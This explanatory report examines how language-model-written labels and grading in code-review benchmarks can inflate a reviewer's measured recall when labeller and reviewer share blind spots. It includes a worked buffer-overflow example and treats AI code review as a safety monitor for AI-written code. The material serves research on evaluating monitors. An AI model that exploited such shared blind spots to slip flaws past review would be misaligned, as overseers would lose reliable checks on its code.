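# Model-written labels for vulnerable code changes in safety evaluation

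## How language models come to label security-relevant code changes

A security-relevant code change is an edit to a program's source code that introduces, removes or leaves in place a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit). Researchers collect these changes, label each one (for example, "this edit created a buffer overflow"), and use them to train and test AI systems that review code. In older datasets, the labels mostly came from experts or simple rules. Language models now produce many of the labels, and often also write the accompanying explanations and grade the system being tested.

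### Commits, pull requests and vulnerability records

Programmers keep a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved edit to one or more files, and version-control software can display it as a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. To add commits to a shared project, a programmer usually opens a pull request, a proposal that others review before merging it.

The diff below shows a small C function and its repair. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar function to compare kinds of vulnerability data.

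```diff
 int read_packet(const char *msg, size_t msg_len) {
     char buf[64];
     size_t len = length_field(msg);   /* the sender picks this number */
+    if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;
     memcpy(buf, msg + 4, len);
     return process(buf);
 }
```

The function copies `len` bytes from a network message into `buf`, which holds 64 bytes. The line marked "+" is the later fix. Without it, a sender who claims a length of 65,535 makes `memcpy` write far past the end of `buf`, overwriting adjacent memory.

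When someone reports a flaw like this in released software, it usually gets a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. The matching CVE record describes it. Over 40,000 CVEs appeared in 2024, according to Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*. A separate scheme, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws into types. The overflow in `read_packet` belongs to CWE-787, "out-of-bounds write". GCVE's *Out-of-bounds Write* entry, in a public vulnerability database, warns that a more specific class might fit better, so even this plain case needs some judgement.

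### From the fix back to the cause

CVE IDs and CWE classes do not identify the commit that created a vulnerability, so dataset builders first look for the fixing change, the commit that repaired it. They then search the project's history for the introducing change, the commit that created the vulnerability. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared manual, rule-based and model-assisted ways of doing both steps on the encryption library OpenSSL and the Linux kernel.

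Even the commit that fixes a vulnerability can be hard to find, because vulnerability records often don't link to it and its message may not mention security. Tran and colleagues ran two tools on the same OpenSSL information. One ranks candidate commits by strict rules, and the other ranks them with a language model. The tools had only 16 fixing commits in common. The rule-based tool found 113 that no other method found, and the language-model tool found 145 such commits. A plain keyword search of commit messages returned 1,086 candidates.

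The standard method for tracing a fix back to the commit that caused the flaw is SZZ, an algorithm from 2005. It takes the lines that the fix deleted or modified and looks up which commit last changed them. That commit may only have edited code that was already vulnerable, so V-SZZ, a variant for security work, follows the lines further back. For the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2024-4741, SZZ and V-SZZ identify different commits. Another weakness is that a tool that starts from deleted lines cannot trace a fix that deletes nothing, such as the one to `read_packet`. Any C programmer would look for the commit that introduced the unchecked `memcpy`. Model-assisted tracing should help in such cases, because a language model can take the purpose of a change into account.

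Developers have sometimes already identified the commit that introduced a vulnerability. The Linux project recommends that a developer who fixes a vulnerability name the faulty commit in the commit message, a custom OpenSSL doesn't have. Tran and colleagues used those Linux references as their manual labels.

The label "safe" usually rests on less evidence. Tran and colleagues followed common practice and counted every commit that the tracing did not reach as safe. But in their Linux data, 68% of vulnerabilities took more than a year to fix and 28% took more than five, so some "safe" commits contain flaws that nobody has reported yet.

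### Where a model enters the pipeline

A labeller is the person, rule, program run or language model that assigns the answer for an item. Labelling is one of six jobs a language model can do in making and using such a dataset.

A language model can also write the code that is labeled. *LLMVul* (2026) collects about 21,400 C and C++ functions that AI coding assistants wrote in 226 production repositories, and labels 1,540 of them (7.2%) vulnerable.

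*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a benchmark built from 265 vulnerable changes in nine projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and Chrome's JavaScript engine V8. The pipeline starts with public security reports and the commits that fixed the flaws. An AI agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, drafts a reference explanation of each flaw that covers its root cause, its impact and the relevant places in the code. The agent also traces the commit that introduced the flaw, which amounts to labeling that commit as vulnerable. If the later fix does not apply cleanly to the old code, the agent adapts it.

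Yang and colleagues then check the labels. For most cases they have a triggering input, which exposes the flaw when the program runs. They run it on three versions of the program, from before the introducing change, after that change, and after the repair. The failure must appear only in the second version. A model may have written the input, but its opinion does not affect whether the program crashes. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48. The checks cover the labels but not the reference explanations, and Yang and colleagues did not audit all of those by hand.

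A model can also filter the data. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a test that Airbnb built from its own vulnerabilities, which came from bug-bounty reports, outside penetration tests and its own engineers. For 40 cases, a model proposed the pull request that introduced the flaw, and one of the authors confirmed it by hand. For another 49 cases, without this human step, a model read the vulnerability report and checked whether it could detect the flaw in the code before and after the fix. The test kept only cases where the model clearly detected the flaw before the fix and clearly did not detect it afterwards. This filter affects which flaws the test covers even when every remaining label is correct, because it excludes flaws that the model cannot recognise even with the report. Models can also filter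 data before people label it. In *SeRe* (2026), a dataset of security-related review comments, a model's predictions guided the choice of comments for people to annotate.

The fifth job is to learn from the labels. *SecureReviewer* (2025) uses one automated pipeline to collect and refine the data for both training and evaluating a security reviewer.

The last task is to judge the answers. The reviewer, which is the AI system under test, writes its findings in ordinary language, so they can't be graded by running a program. A yes-or-no verdict is not enough either, because a reviewer can flag the right line for the wrong reason. For example, a reviewer that flags the `memcpy` line in `read_packet` because "`msg` might be empty" has missed the overflow. In 68% of misses in SecPRBench, the reviewer reported something in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. *From Verdict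 to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore gives each of its test cases a rubric with the target flaw, the acceptable descriptions of its mechanism, the code evidence that a reviewer must produce, and the findings that earn no credit.

In SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 grades the reviews. It derives three to six conditions from the reference explanation, compares the reviewer's findings with them, and then checks that the flaw is present in the code under review. A model drafted much of the answer key, which consists of the labels and reference explanations, and another model from the same company applied it. Both are also among the eight reviewers that the benchmark ranks. Yang and colleagues disclose this and report that replacing an older Claude judge with Opus 5.5 changed only seven of Opus 5.5's own results, four up and three down. That is mildly reassuring, but two Claude judges could easily make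 the same mistake. At Airbnb, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was likewise both the judge and one of the three models under test. Practice elsewhere varies, and *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) records for each study whether a model graded the answers and whether people validated the results.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

A label can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it, whether a person or a model assigns it. Nong and colleagues rank that evidence on an "evidence ladder", from a bare claim that code is flawed to a demonstration of the flaw. They examined 93 datasets in detail. The last column of the table below gives the number of datasets of each kind and, in brackets, how many have labels that passed an independent check, by execution or human review.

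| Evidence | In the example | Establishes | Leaves open | Datasets (checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tag | CWE-787 and a severity score | Someone filed a flaw under this category | Whether the code has the flaw | 3 (0) |
| "Vulnerable" label | `read_packet`, marked vulnerable | A person, rule or model classed the function as unsafe | Which line, why, and whether an attacker can reach it | 41 (14 of the 36 with a grade) |
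| Written rationale | "The sender controls `len`, and nothing ties it to the size of `buf`" | Why the labeller thought so | Whether the reasoning is right | 8 (6) |
| Patch | The added line | A developer with authority over the code acted on the problem | Whether the repair is complete, and whether every edited line concerns security | 14 (7) |
| Triggering input | A message that claims 65,535 bytes | The overflow happens when this program runs | Other routes to the flaw, and other flaws | 24 (23) |

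The remaining three datasets hold records of program or agent runs, which need interpretation before they can label anything.

A rationale is in the middle of the table, but it isn't really stronger evidence than a bare label, because it explains the label without further proving it and often has the same author. Models have also replaced people more completely in writing rationales than in producing anything else in the table. Nong and colleagues found one collection of 174 explanations by security experts, while a collection of 53,693 came entirely from a model. In one of the datasets they reviewed, eight doctoral students consistently gave the generated explanations lower scores than a language model gave them.

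Patched code can also still be vulnerable. The repaired `read_packet` compares `len` with the size of `buf`, but nothing compares it with `msg_len`. A ten-byte message with a stated length of 60 passes the new check, and `memcpy` then reads past the end of the message. Labeling the repaired version "safe" is therefore wrong, and replaying the 65,535-byte input would not reveal the mistake, since that input now fails harmlessly.

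The strongest check, confirming a vulnerability by running an exploit, takes a lot of work. One team in the survey went through roughly 2,500 sources and 448 CVEs to get 23 usable exploits, and 78.9% of CVEs have no public triggering input. Some flaws, such as hard-coded passwords or weak cryptography, do not show up in a test run, and at least one executable benchmark has a model judge them instead.

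Easily collected data also lacks context. Only one of the 41 code datasets includes real vulnerabilities in their full context, compared with 16 of the 24 datasets with triggering inputs. Most code datasets contain single functions taken out of their projects. The missing code could determine whether `read_packet` is vulnerable, because no attacker can reach the overflow if every caller already rejects long messages.

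These counts describe prominent datasets that Nong and colleagues deliberately chose, so they are not estimates for the whole field. The figure of 23 out of 24 is partly true by definition, because a successful run counts as a check. A language model drafted the survey's records, and Nong and colleagues then verified them against the papers, so the survey also uses model-written labels with a human check.

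### Labels for training and labels for scoring

The same label can be used to train the reviewer or to score it. A wrong label in training teaches the reviewer something false, which a test with correct answers can reveal. But if the label used for scoring is wrong, the test counts a wrong answer as correct, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless someone checks the answer key.

Tran and colleagues kept the two uses separate. They built 28 datasets with different labelling methods, trained six kinds of prediction model on them, and scored all the models for a given project on the same test set. Labelling fixes manually and tracing them with V-SZZ worked best for deciding which commits are vulnerable and which to inspect first. For locating the faulty lines, the best combination was labelling fixes with strict rules and tracing them with a language model. The commit-level scores for OpenSSL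 may favour models trained on V-SZZ labels, because OpenSSL has no human record of the commits that introduced vulnerabilities and its test labels also came from V-SZZ. The line-level test avoids part of this problem because two researchers marked the faulty lines by hand, but it covers only 40 commits.

The strongest evidence is used almost entirely for testing models. Nong and colleagues examined 41 code datasets, 25 of which are used to train models. None of the 24 datasets with triggering inputs are used for training. Models that review code therefore learn from weaker labels, and whether they are tested on stronger ones depends on who wrote the test.

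### What rides on the score

AI systems now produce code faster than people can read it. GitHub handled a billion commits in 2025 and, by early April 2026, 275 million a week, according to Tran and colleagues. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that nobody can assume that code-writing systems are trustworthy or correct, and that severe flaws may enter by accident or by intent. They treat automated review as one of several safety monitors. In a presentation of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's review model reads every internal pull request, and that the code's writer and reviewer are part of the same Codex model.

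A safety evaluation tests an AI reviewer by giving it code changes with known flaws, submitted by people or by AI systems, and measuring recall, the share of vulnerable changes it finds. In SecPRBench, recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. A company that sees high recall may let the AI reviewer replace a human one, or let a coding agent merge its own work. If recall is inflated because the test didn't count some flaws, the company will trust the reviewer too much, and flaws like those will get through.

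A language model that labels code changes may miss the same flaws as the model trained or tested on those labels. The test then counts their shared mistakes as correct answers, which inflates the score. How far can anyone rely on model-written labels when this can happen, and what evidence from outside these models can show that a score is wrong?

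## What errors in the answer key do to a score

An error in the answer key raises a reviewer's score if the reviewer makes the same mistake and lowers it if the reviewer is right. Theorists have studied wrong labels, or "label noise", since the 1980s, mostly to learn how they affect training. Much of that theory also applies to scoring, but how reassuring it is depends on how the errors are spread over the items.

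### Three kinds of label noise

In the simplest case, uniform noise, the labeller gives every item a wrong label with the same probability η, which is below one half. A reviewer disagrees with such a key in two situations: the reviewer is wrong and the label is right, or the reverse. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, adds up the two cases for a reviewer with true error rate R:

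measured error = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + R(1 − 2η)

With 10% noise, a reviewer that is wrong on 8% of changes has a measured error of 16.4%, and one that is wrong on 12% has a measured error of 19.6%. Both reviewers look worse than they are, but their ranking is still correct, and anyone who knows the noise rate η can calculate the true error R from the measured one. In training, the only effect of uniform noise is that more examples are needed. The sample size that Diochnos proves sufficient grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is about 1.6 times as large with 10% noise as with clean labels, and 25 times as large with 40% noise.

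Class-dependent noise has a separate error rate for each true answer. A labeller might miss 20% of vulnerable changes and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyses this case, assuming the two rates add up to less than one. Its results imply that a model trained on this labeller's answers as if they were true would flag a change only when the chance of a flaw exceeds 60%, instead of 50%.

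They also show how to undo the damage. Let V be the training penalty for the model's answer if the change is vulnerable, and S the penalty if it is safe. With the rates above, the corrected penalty is

- (0.95·V − 0.20·S) / 0.75 when the label is "vulnerable"
- (0.80·S − 0.05·V) / 0.75 when the label is "safe"

A truly vulnerable change gets the first label 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the average penalty is exactly V. Training can therefore work as if the labels were clean, provided that someone knows the two rates or can tune them.

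Class-dependent noise in the answer key can change which of two reviewers scores better, even if their errors are independent of the labeller's. If the key misses 20% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of safe changes, each missed flaw adds on average only 0.6 to the measured error count (1 − 2 × 0.20), while each false alarm adds 0.9 (1 − 2 × 0.05). Suppose one reviewer misses 50 flaws and raises 40 false alarms, and a second misses 30 and raises 55. The second makes fewer mistakes, 85 against 90. But leaving out the errors that the key adds equally to both, its average measured count is higher, 67.5 against 66, because the key's higher miss rate reduces the count for missed flaws more than for false alarms.

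Under item-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies with the item. For example, a labeller may almost always spot an unchecked `memcpy` but almost never spot a missing permission check. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if every item's chance of a wrong label is below one half and doesn't depend on the true answer. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) has a similar condition for when that chance does depend on the true answer: each item then has two error rates, which must sum to less than one. Both conditions must hold for every item, so it isn't enough for labels to be mostly right on average.

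Menon and colleagues' result also applies only to the plain count of errors. It fails for measures such as the F-score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged changes that really are vulnerable). A security team, for example, may want to flag any change with at least a 20% chance of a flaw. Of the changes right at that cutoff, 20% are labelled "vulnerable" if the labeller is never wrong, but 38% are if it is wrong 30% of the time. If the labeller's error rate varies across changes, no single threshold on the noisy labels works for all of them, and setting the right one requires knowing the error rate on each item.

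### Why more data does not fill a blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of flaw that a model systematically misses. Such misses are item-dependent noise, which model-written labels seem prone to. In *MIND*, Ren (2026) argues that a model's labelling errors come from its learned habits, so it keeps mislabelling items with the same features. His experiments use images and 3D scans, but his argument isn't specific to them. Diochnos likewise notes that labels from a previously trained model can be wrong more than half the time in some regions. Even so, recent theory such as *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) still makes the standard assumption that errors depend only on the true class.

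That assumption hides differences in which flaws labellers miss. Suppose 40 of 200 vulnerable changes lack a permission check, and two labellers each miss 20% of the 200. The first has a 20% chance of missing any flaw. The second misses all 40 changes that lack a permission check and finds the other 160. A correction based on class-level error rates treats the two labellers alike because their rates are identical.

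Repeated runs and more code help only with the first labeller. If its errors vary from run to run, taking the majority of three runs cuts its misses from 20% to 10.4%, and five runs cut them to 5.8%. The second labeller misses all 40 missing permission checks however many times it is run. With ten times as much code, the first labeller would correctly mark about 320 of 400 missing permission checks, which is plenty to learn from, but the second would label all 400 "safe".

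Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a limit on what any training method can do. For each item they compare two probabilities: that the noisy label is "vulnerable", and that the item really is. The "relative signal strength" of the labels is

(noisy probability − ½) / (true probability − ½), or zero if this is negative.

If 90% of changes of some kind are vulnerable and the labeller marks 60% of them as vulnerable, the strength is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If it marks only 10% of them, the strength is zero, because the more common label is the wrong one. Let ε be the share of all changes on which the strength may be as low as zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two possible labels, the error rate any training method can guarantee exceeds the best achievable rate by at least ε/2 plus a term that shrinks as data grows. The 40 missing permission checks are 4% of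 a set of 1,000 changes, so the guaranteed rate is at least two percentage points above the best. The bound is ε/2 rather than ε because a learner that could identify those changes could at least guess at random on them and be right about half the time. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, also found a lower limit on the error that more data does not remove and that is proportional to the noise level.

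More sophisticated training methods don't remove the floor. Zhu and colleagues show that ignoring the noise is close to optimal in the worst case. Ren tries to do better by sorting items into groups with a common error pattern and estimating each group's error rates separately. These groups could plausibly be kinds of vulnerability, but his proof that the rates can be recovered assumes that the labeller is right more often than wrong within each group. That assumption fails when the labeller misses every case of one kind.

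A larger test set makes the score more precise but no more accurate, because a larger sample cannot reduce bias from wrong labels (*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, 2023). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reports that, for measures of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, averaging several labellers or taking their majority vote does not in general remove the bias either.

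### How often two models are wrong together

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the labeller's. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) drops that assumption and derives bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes and the labeller's are related. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often two models fail together.

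Let E₁ be 1 when the labeller is wrong about an item and 0 otherwise, and let E₂ be the same for the reviewer. The error rates p₁ and p₂ are the averages of E₁ and E₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. The covariance of the two is that average minus p₁p₂. The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which for a variable that is 0 or 1 are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

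joint error rate = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each miss 20% of flaws would both miss 4% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, they would both miss 4% + 0.5 × (20% × 80%) = 12%, three times as many. The additional 8 percentage points are the excess from shared errors.

The error rates also limit the overlap. Two models can't fail together more often than the better one fails at all, and if their error rates sum to more than one, some overlap is unavoidable:

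max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint error rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These bounds are wide. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint error rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5%. Two accurate models may therefore share nearly all of the better one's mistakes or almost none. The correlation between their errors can reach 1 only if the error rates are equal. Its maximum in this example is about 0.69, so a modest-looking correlation can mean a large overlap.

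### One reviewer, three scores

The formula can show how one reviewer scores against different keys with the same error rates. In this example, 200 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable. The labeller misses 20% of the vulnerable changes (40) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones (another 40). The key marks 200 changes as vulnerable, which is the correct total, but 40 of them are safe. The reviewer has the same two error rates, so its true recall is always 80%. Only the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the labeller's varies from key to key, and for each key it is the same among vulnerable and safe changes.

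| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable: both find the flaw | 128 | 144 | 160 |
| Vulnerable: only the labeller finds it | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Vulnerable: only the reviewer finds it | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Vulnerable: both miss it | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Safe: both flag it | 2 | 21 | 40 |
| Safe: only the labeller flags it | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Safe: only the reviewer flags it | 38 | 19 | 0 |
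| Safe: neither flags it | 722 | 741 | 760 |
| Marked vulnerable in the key | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Of those, flagged by the reviewer | 130 | 165 | 200 |
| **Measured recall** | **65%** | **82.5%** | **100%** |
| **True recall** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |

In the middle column, for example, both models miss 12% of the 200 vulnerable changes, or 24. Both wrongly flag 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 2.625% of the 800 safe ones, or 21. Measured recall is the number of changes that both models flag (144 vulnerable and 21 safe) divided by the 200 that the key marks vulnerable.

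If the answer key's errors are independent of the reviewer's, the reviewer scores 15 points lower than it should. The 32 flaws that only the reviewer finds count as false alarms, and the 38 safe changes that only the key flags count as misses. If the key and the reviewer make the same errors, the reviewer gets a perfect score, and the 40 flaws that both miss count as correct "safe" verdicts.

For this key, measured recall is 65% plus 35 points times the correlation. It equals the true 80% at a correlation of about 0.43, where the loss from the labeller's own errors cancels the gain from errors it shares with the reviewer. A team that knew the reviewer's true recall would see the two figures match and conclude that the key was sound, although 80 of its labels are wrong. The next reviewer, with a different correlation, could score 15 points too low or 20 too high. Correlations near 0.43 are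 a realistic concern, since Gorbett and colleagues measured averages between 0.25 and 0.42 on general true-or-false claims.

Shared false alarms matter as much as shared misses here. Of the 35 points between the first column and the last, 19 come from safe changes that both models flag. False alarms distort the score more when flaws are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 changes are vulnerable, the same labeller correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 495, so most of the changes marked "vulnerable" in its key are safe. Against that key, an independent reviewer with a true recall of 80% would have a measured recall of about 15%, while an exact copy of the labeller would get 100%.

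### What agreement leaves open

Without the true answers, nobody can see the rows of that table. At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator can see only that both models flag 165 changes, each flags another 35 alone, and neither flags the remaining 765. A flawless key and a reviewer with a true recall of 82.5% would produce the same four numbers, and so would two models that both missed a hundred flaws among the 765. Agreement includes cases where both models are right and cases where both are wrong, and nobody can tell from the counts how many there are of each.

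Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true one. These 6 contradictions show that the models share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. The method misses the other 4 shared errors because the models rejected the true claim in those pairs, which made their answers consistent.

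For code review, the pair could be "an attacker can overflow this buffer" and "no attacker can overflow this buffer". Asking both would catch a model that tends to say yes to everything. It would do little to reveal a blind spot, because a model that doesn't recognise a flaw can deny it consistently. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no stronger lower bound on shared error is possible from the models' answers to such pairs alone.

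### When the reviewer learns from the same labeller

Training a reviewer on a labeller's output is a direct way to raise the correlation between them. SecureReviewer is an example, since its training and test data come from the same automated pipeline.

A simple model of imitation is a reviewer that copies the labeller's verdict on some share of the changes and judges the rest independently, with the same 20% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the labeller. The correlation between their errors equals the share copied. Measured recall is 82.5% if the reviewer copies half of the verdicts, 96.5% if it copies 90%, and 100% if it copies them all, while true recall stays at 80%. Training rewards agreement with the labeller, and a test that uses the same labeller's key measures that agreement again on new changes.

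Errors in a model's labels are one source of self-bias, the extra score that a model gets on a test it wrote or labelled itself. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this part "wrong label bias" and defines it as the rise in a model's score, relative to other models, when human-written questions carry that model's labels instead of human ones.

A reviewer can reproduce the labeller's errors on new code only if those errors are predictable from the code. If the errors are random, a capable reviewer with enough training data learns the truth and finds all 200 flaws without false alarms. It then matches only 160 of the 200 changes marked vulnerable in the key, for a measured recall of 80%. If the errors are systematic, the reviewer can learn the labeller's own rule, which gives it a measured recall of 100% even though it misses 40 of the flaws, for a true recall of 80%. Researchers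 on spam filters had a similar concern. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reported that labels from users and outside judges had higher error rates than the best filters.

There is some evidence that models learn the systematic errors in an answer key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. It also ranked 34 models on only the ImageNet images whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original, incorrect labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first.

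The size of that swing may be partly due to how the researchers chose the items. They used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels and kept the cases where people agreed with the suggested correction, which should favour similar models. Correcting the labels on the full ImageNet test set left the ranking largely unchanged. But they calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled items rose from about 3% to 9%, and a model-written key for security flaws could easily have an error rate that high.

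A model trained on another model's labels can still become more accurate than the labeller. The best-understood way is by averaging out the labeller's random errors, which works only if the labeller is right more than half the time on a given pattern. If the labeller catches 60% of missing permission checks, a trained model that can recognise the pattern matches the labels best by flagging all of them. If the labeller catches only 40%, the trained model matches the labels best by flagging none, and ends up worse than the labeller. Using a smaller model may also help, since Northcutt and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to absorb a labeller's systematic mistakes.

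The other route is training data that doesn't come from the labeller, such as fixes by developers who know the code. Suppose a perfect copy of the second labeller learns from such fixes to find the 40 missing permission checks as well. Its true recall rises from 80% to 100%. On the labeller's key, its recall stays at 100%, but its measured precision falls from 100% to 83% because the 40 new finds count as false alarms, so a team that went by the score would keep the old version.

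## What model collapse theory says about a labelling pipeline

So far, the reviewer has learned from a labeller only once. A team may also repeat the step, using each version of the reviewer to label the training code for the next. Such loops can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that builds up over the generations, which researchers have studied mainly in models that generate text or images. If model collapse also affects security labels, rare kinds of flaw should be the first to disappear from them.

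### How refitting loses the tails

The mechanism appears even with a single normal distribution. Suppose we draw ten numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We fit a new normal distribution to them, using their average as its mean and their average squared distance from that mean as its variance. We then discard the numbers, draw ten from the new distribution, and repeat.

Each round adds two errors. The average of ten numbers is never exactly the true centre, so the curve moves. The numbers also lie closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the new variance averages nine tenths of the old one. Nothing corrects either error, because the next round uses only the new numbers. After k rounds, the average variance is 0.9ᵏ, and the variance of the centre's position is 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

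| Round | Average variance of the curve | Typical error of its centre | Draws more than 2 from the centre, at that variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | about 1 in 100 million |

By round 5, the curve has lost 41% of its variance but 80% of its extreme values. Larger samples slow this loss. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that with n draws per round, the spread falls to zero after roughly n rounds. With 1,000 draws, the average variance after ten rounds is still 0.99.

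They also studied data made of separate items, such as words, and found that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. Kinds of vulnerability should behave similarly. Suppose each round randomly samples a large new dataset using the frequencies in the last one. After ten rounds, a kind of flaw that began with one example has an 84% chance of having disappeared. With ten examples the chance is 18%, and with 100 it is practically zero. A kind that has disappeared cannot come back, because later training data won't contain it.

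### Keeping the real data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made model collapse widely known. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the paper showed that indiscriminate training on generated content makes rare events vanish and irreversibly narrows a model's behaviour. Some later theory was even more pessimistic, including a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

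Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most of these studies threw away the old data each round. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories to train the next. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on an equally large but purely synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the training set does not explain the difference.

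An analysis of linear regression shows why. Each model after the first trains on the previous model's answers plus some noise. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds one unit of squared error, for a total of ten after ten rounds. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is a tenth of the pool, so it moves the fit by a tenth of its own error and adds a hundredth of a unit of squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the pool grows at the same rate but is purely synthetic, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and has no upper limit.

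A limit on the average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. Accumulating the data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Rare kinds of vulnerability are more like those details than the major features, so they could disappear in the same way.

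Part of the remaining dispute is over the definition of collapse, which Schaeffer and colleagues discuss in a position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse only if error keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test: a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error has stopped growing can easily still count as collapsed by the stricter test.

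There is less disagreement about what makes a loop stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data that remains, and how the sample size changes over the rounds. But *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one technical source of error is enough to make image generators drift away from the real data, even when they receive fresh samples of it in every round.

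### Which pipelines meet the conditions

Model collapse, in its original form, requires that a model trains on generated data, that the process repeats over generations, and that the generated data replaces the real data. An answer key that a model drafts once and a team uses only for scoring, such as SecPRBench's, meets none of these conditions. Errors in SecPRBench's key can distort scores, as the previous section showed, but they cannot compound because no later model learns from them. Even if a newer model drafted the next edition, it would start again from the vulnerability reports and fixes.

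A reviewer that trains once on a fixed labeller's output meets only the condition about training, so it faces only ordinary label noise.

A reviewer trained in each round only on its predecessor's labels meets all three conditions. Using real code doesn't protect the labels. In the regression analysis by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, too, only the answers are synthetic. Keeping the original human labels in the training data removes the third condition and should limit the damage.

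When labels are yes-or-no, a kind of flaw can also disappear from them in a single round. Suppose a reviewer catches each missing permission check with a probability of 60%, and its successor learns whichever label is more common for that pattern. If most of these changes in the training data are labelled correctly, the successor flags every missing permission check. If most are labelled "safe", it labels them all "safe", and so does every later version trained on its labels. The chance of a "safe" majority is about 2% if the training data contains 101 such changes and 32% if it contains only five, so rare kinds of flaw are again the most exposed.

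### What experiments on code have measured

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether rare kinds of vulnerability disappear in such a loop. The closest work on security is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences. Of the 45 papers that involved training a model, ten (22%) used the output of other models as training data, and none of the ten discussed collapse.

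Evertz and colleagues also retrained a small code model for ten generations, each time on 50,000 Python samples from its predecessor. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The first model's perplexity on the generated code rose over the generations, and so did the variation between samples. This shows drift, but not which kinds of code disappeared. They suggest that a model used for vulnerability detection might come to find fewer flaws, but they did not test this.

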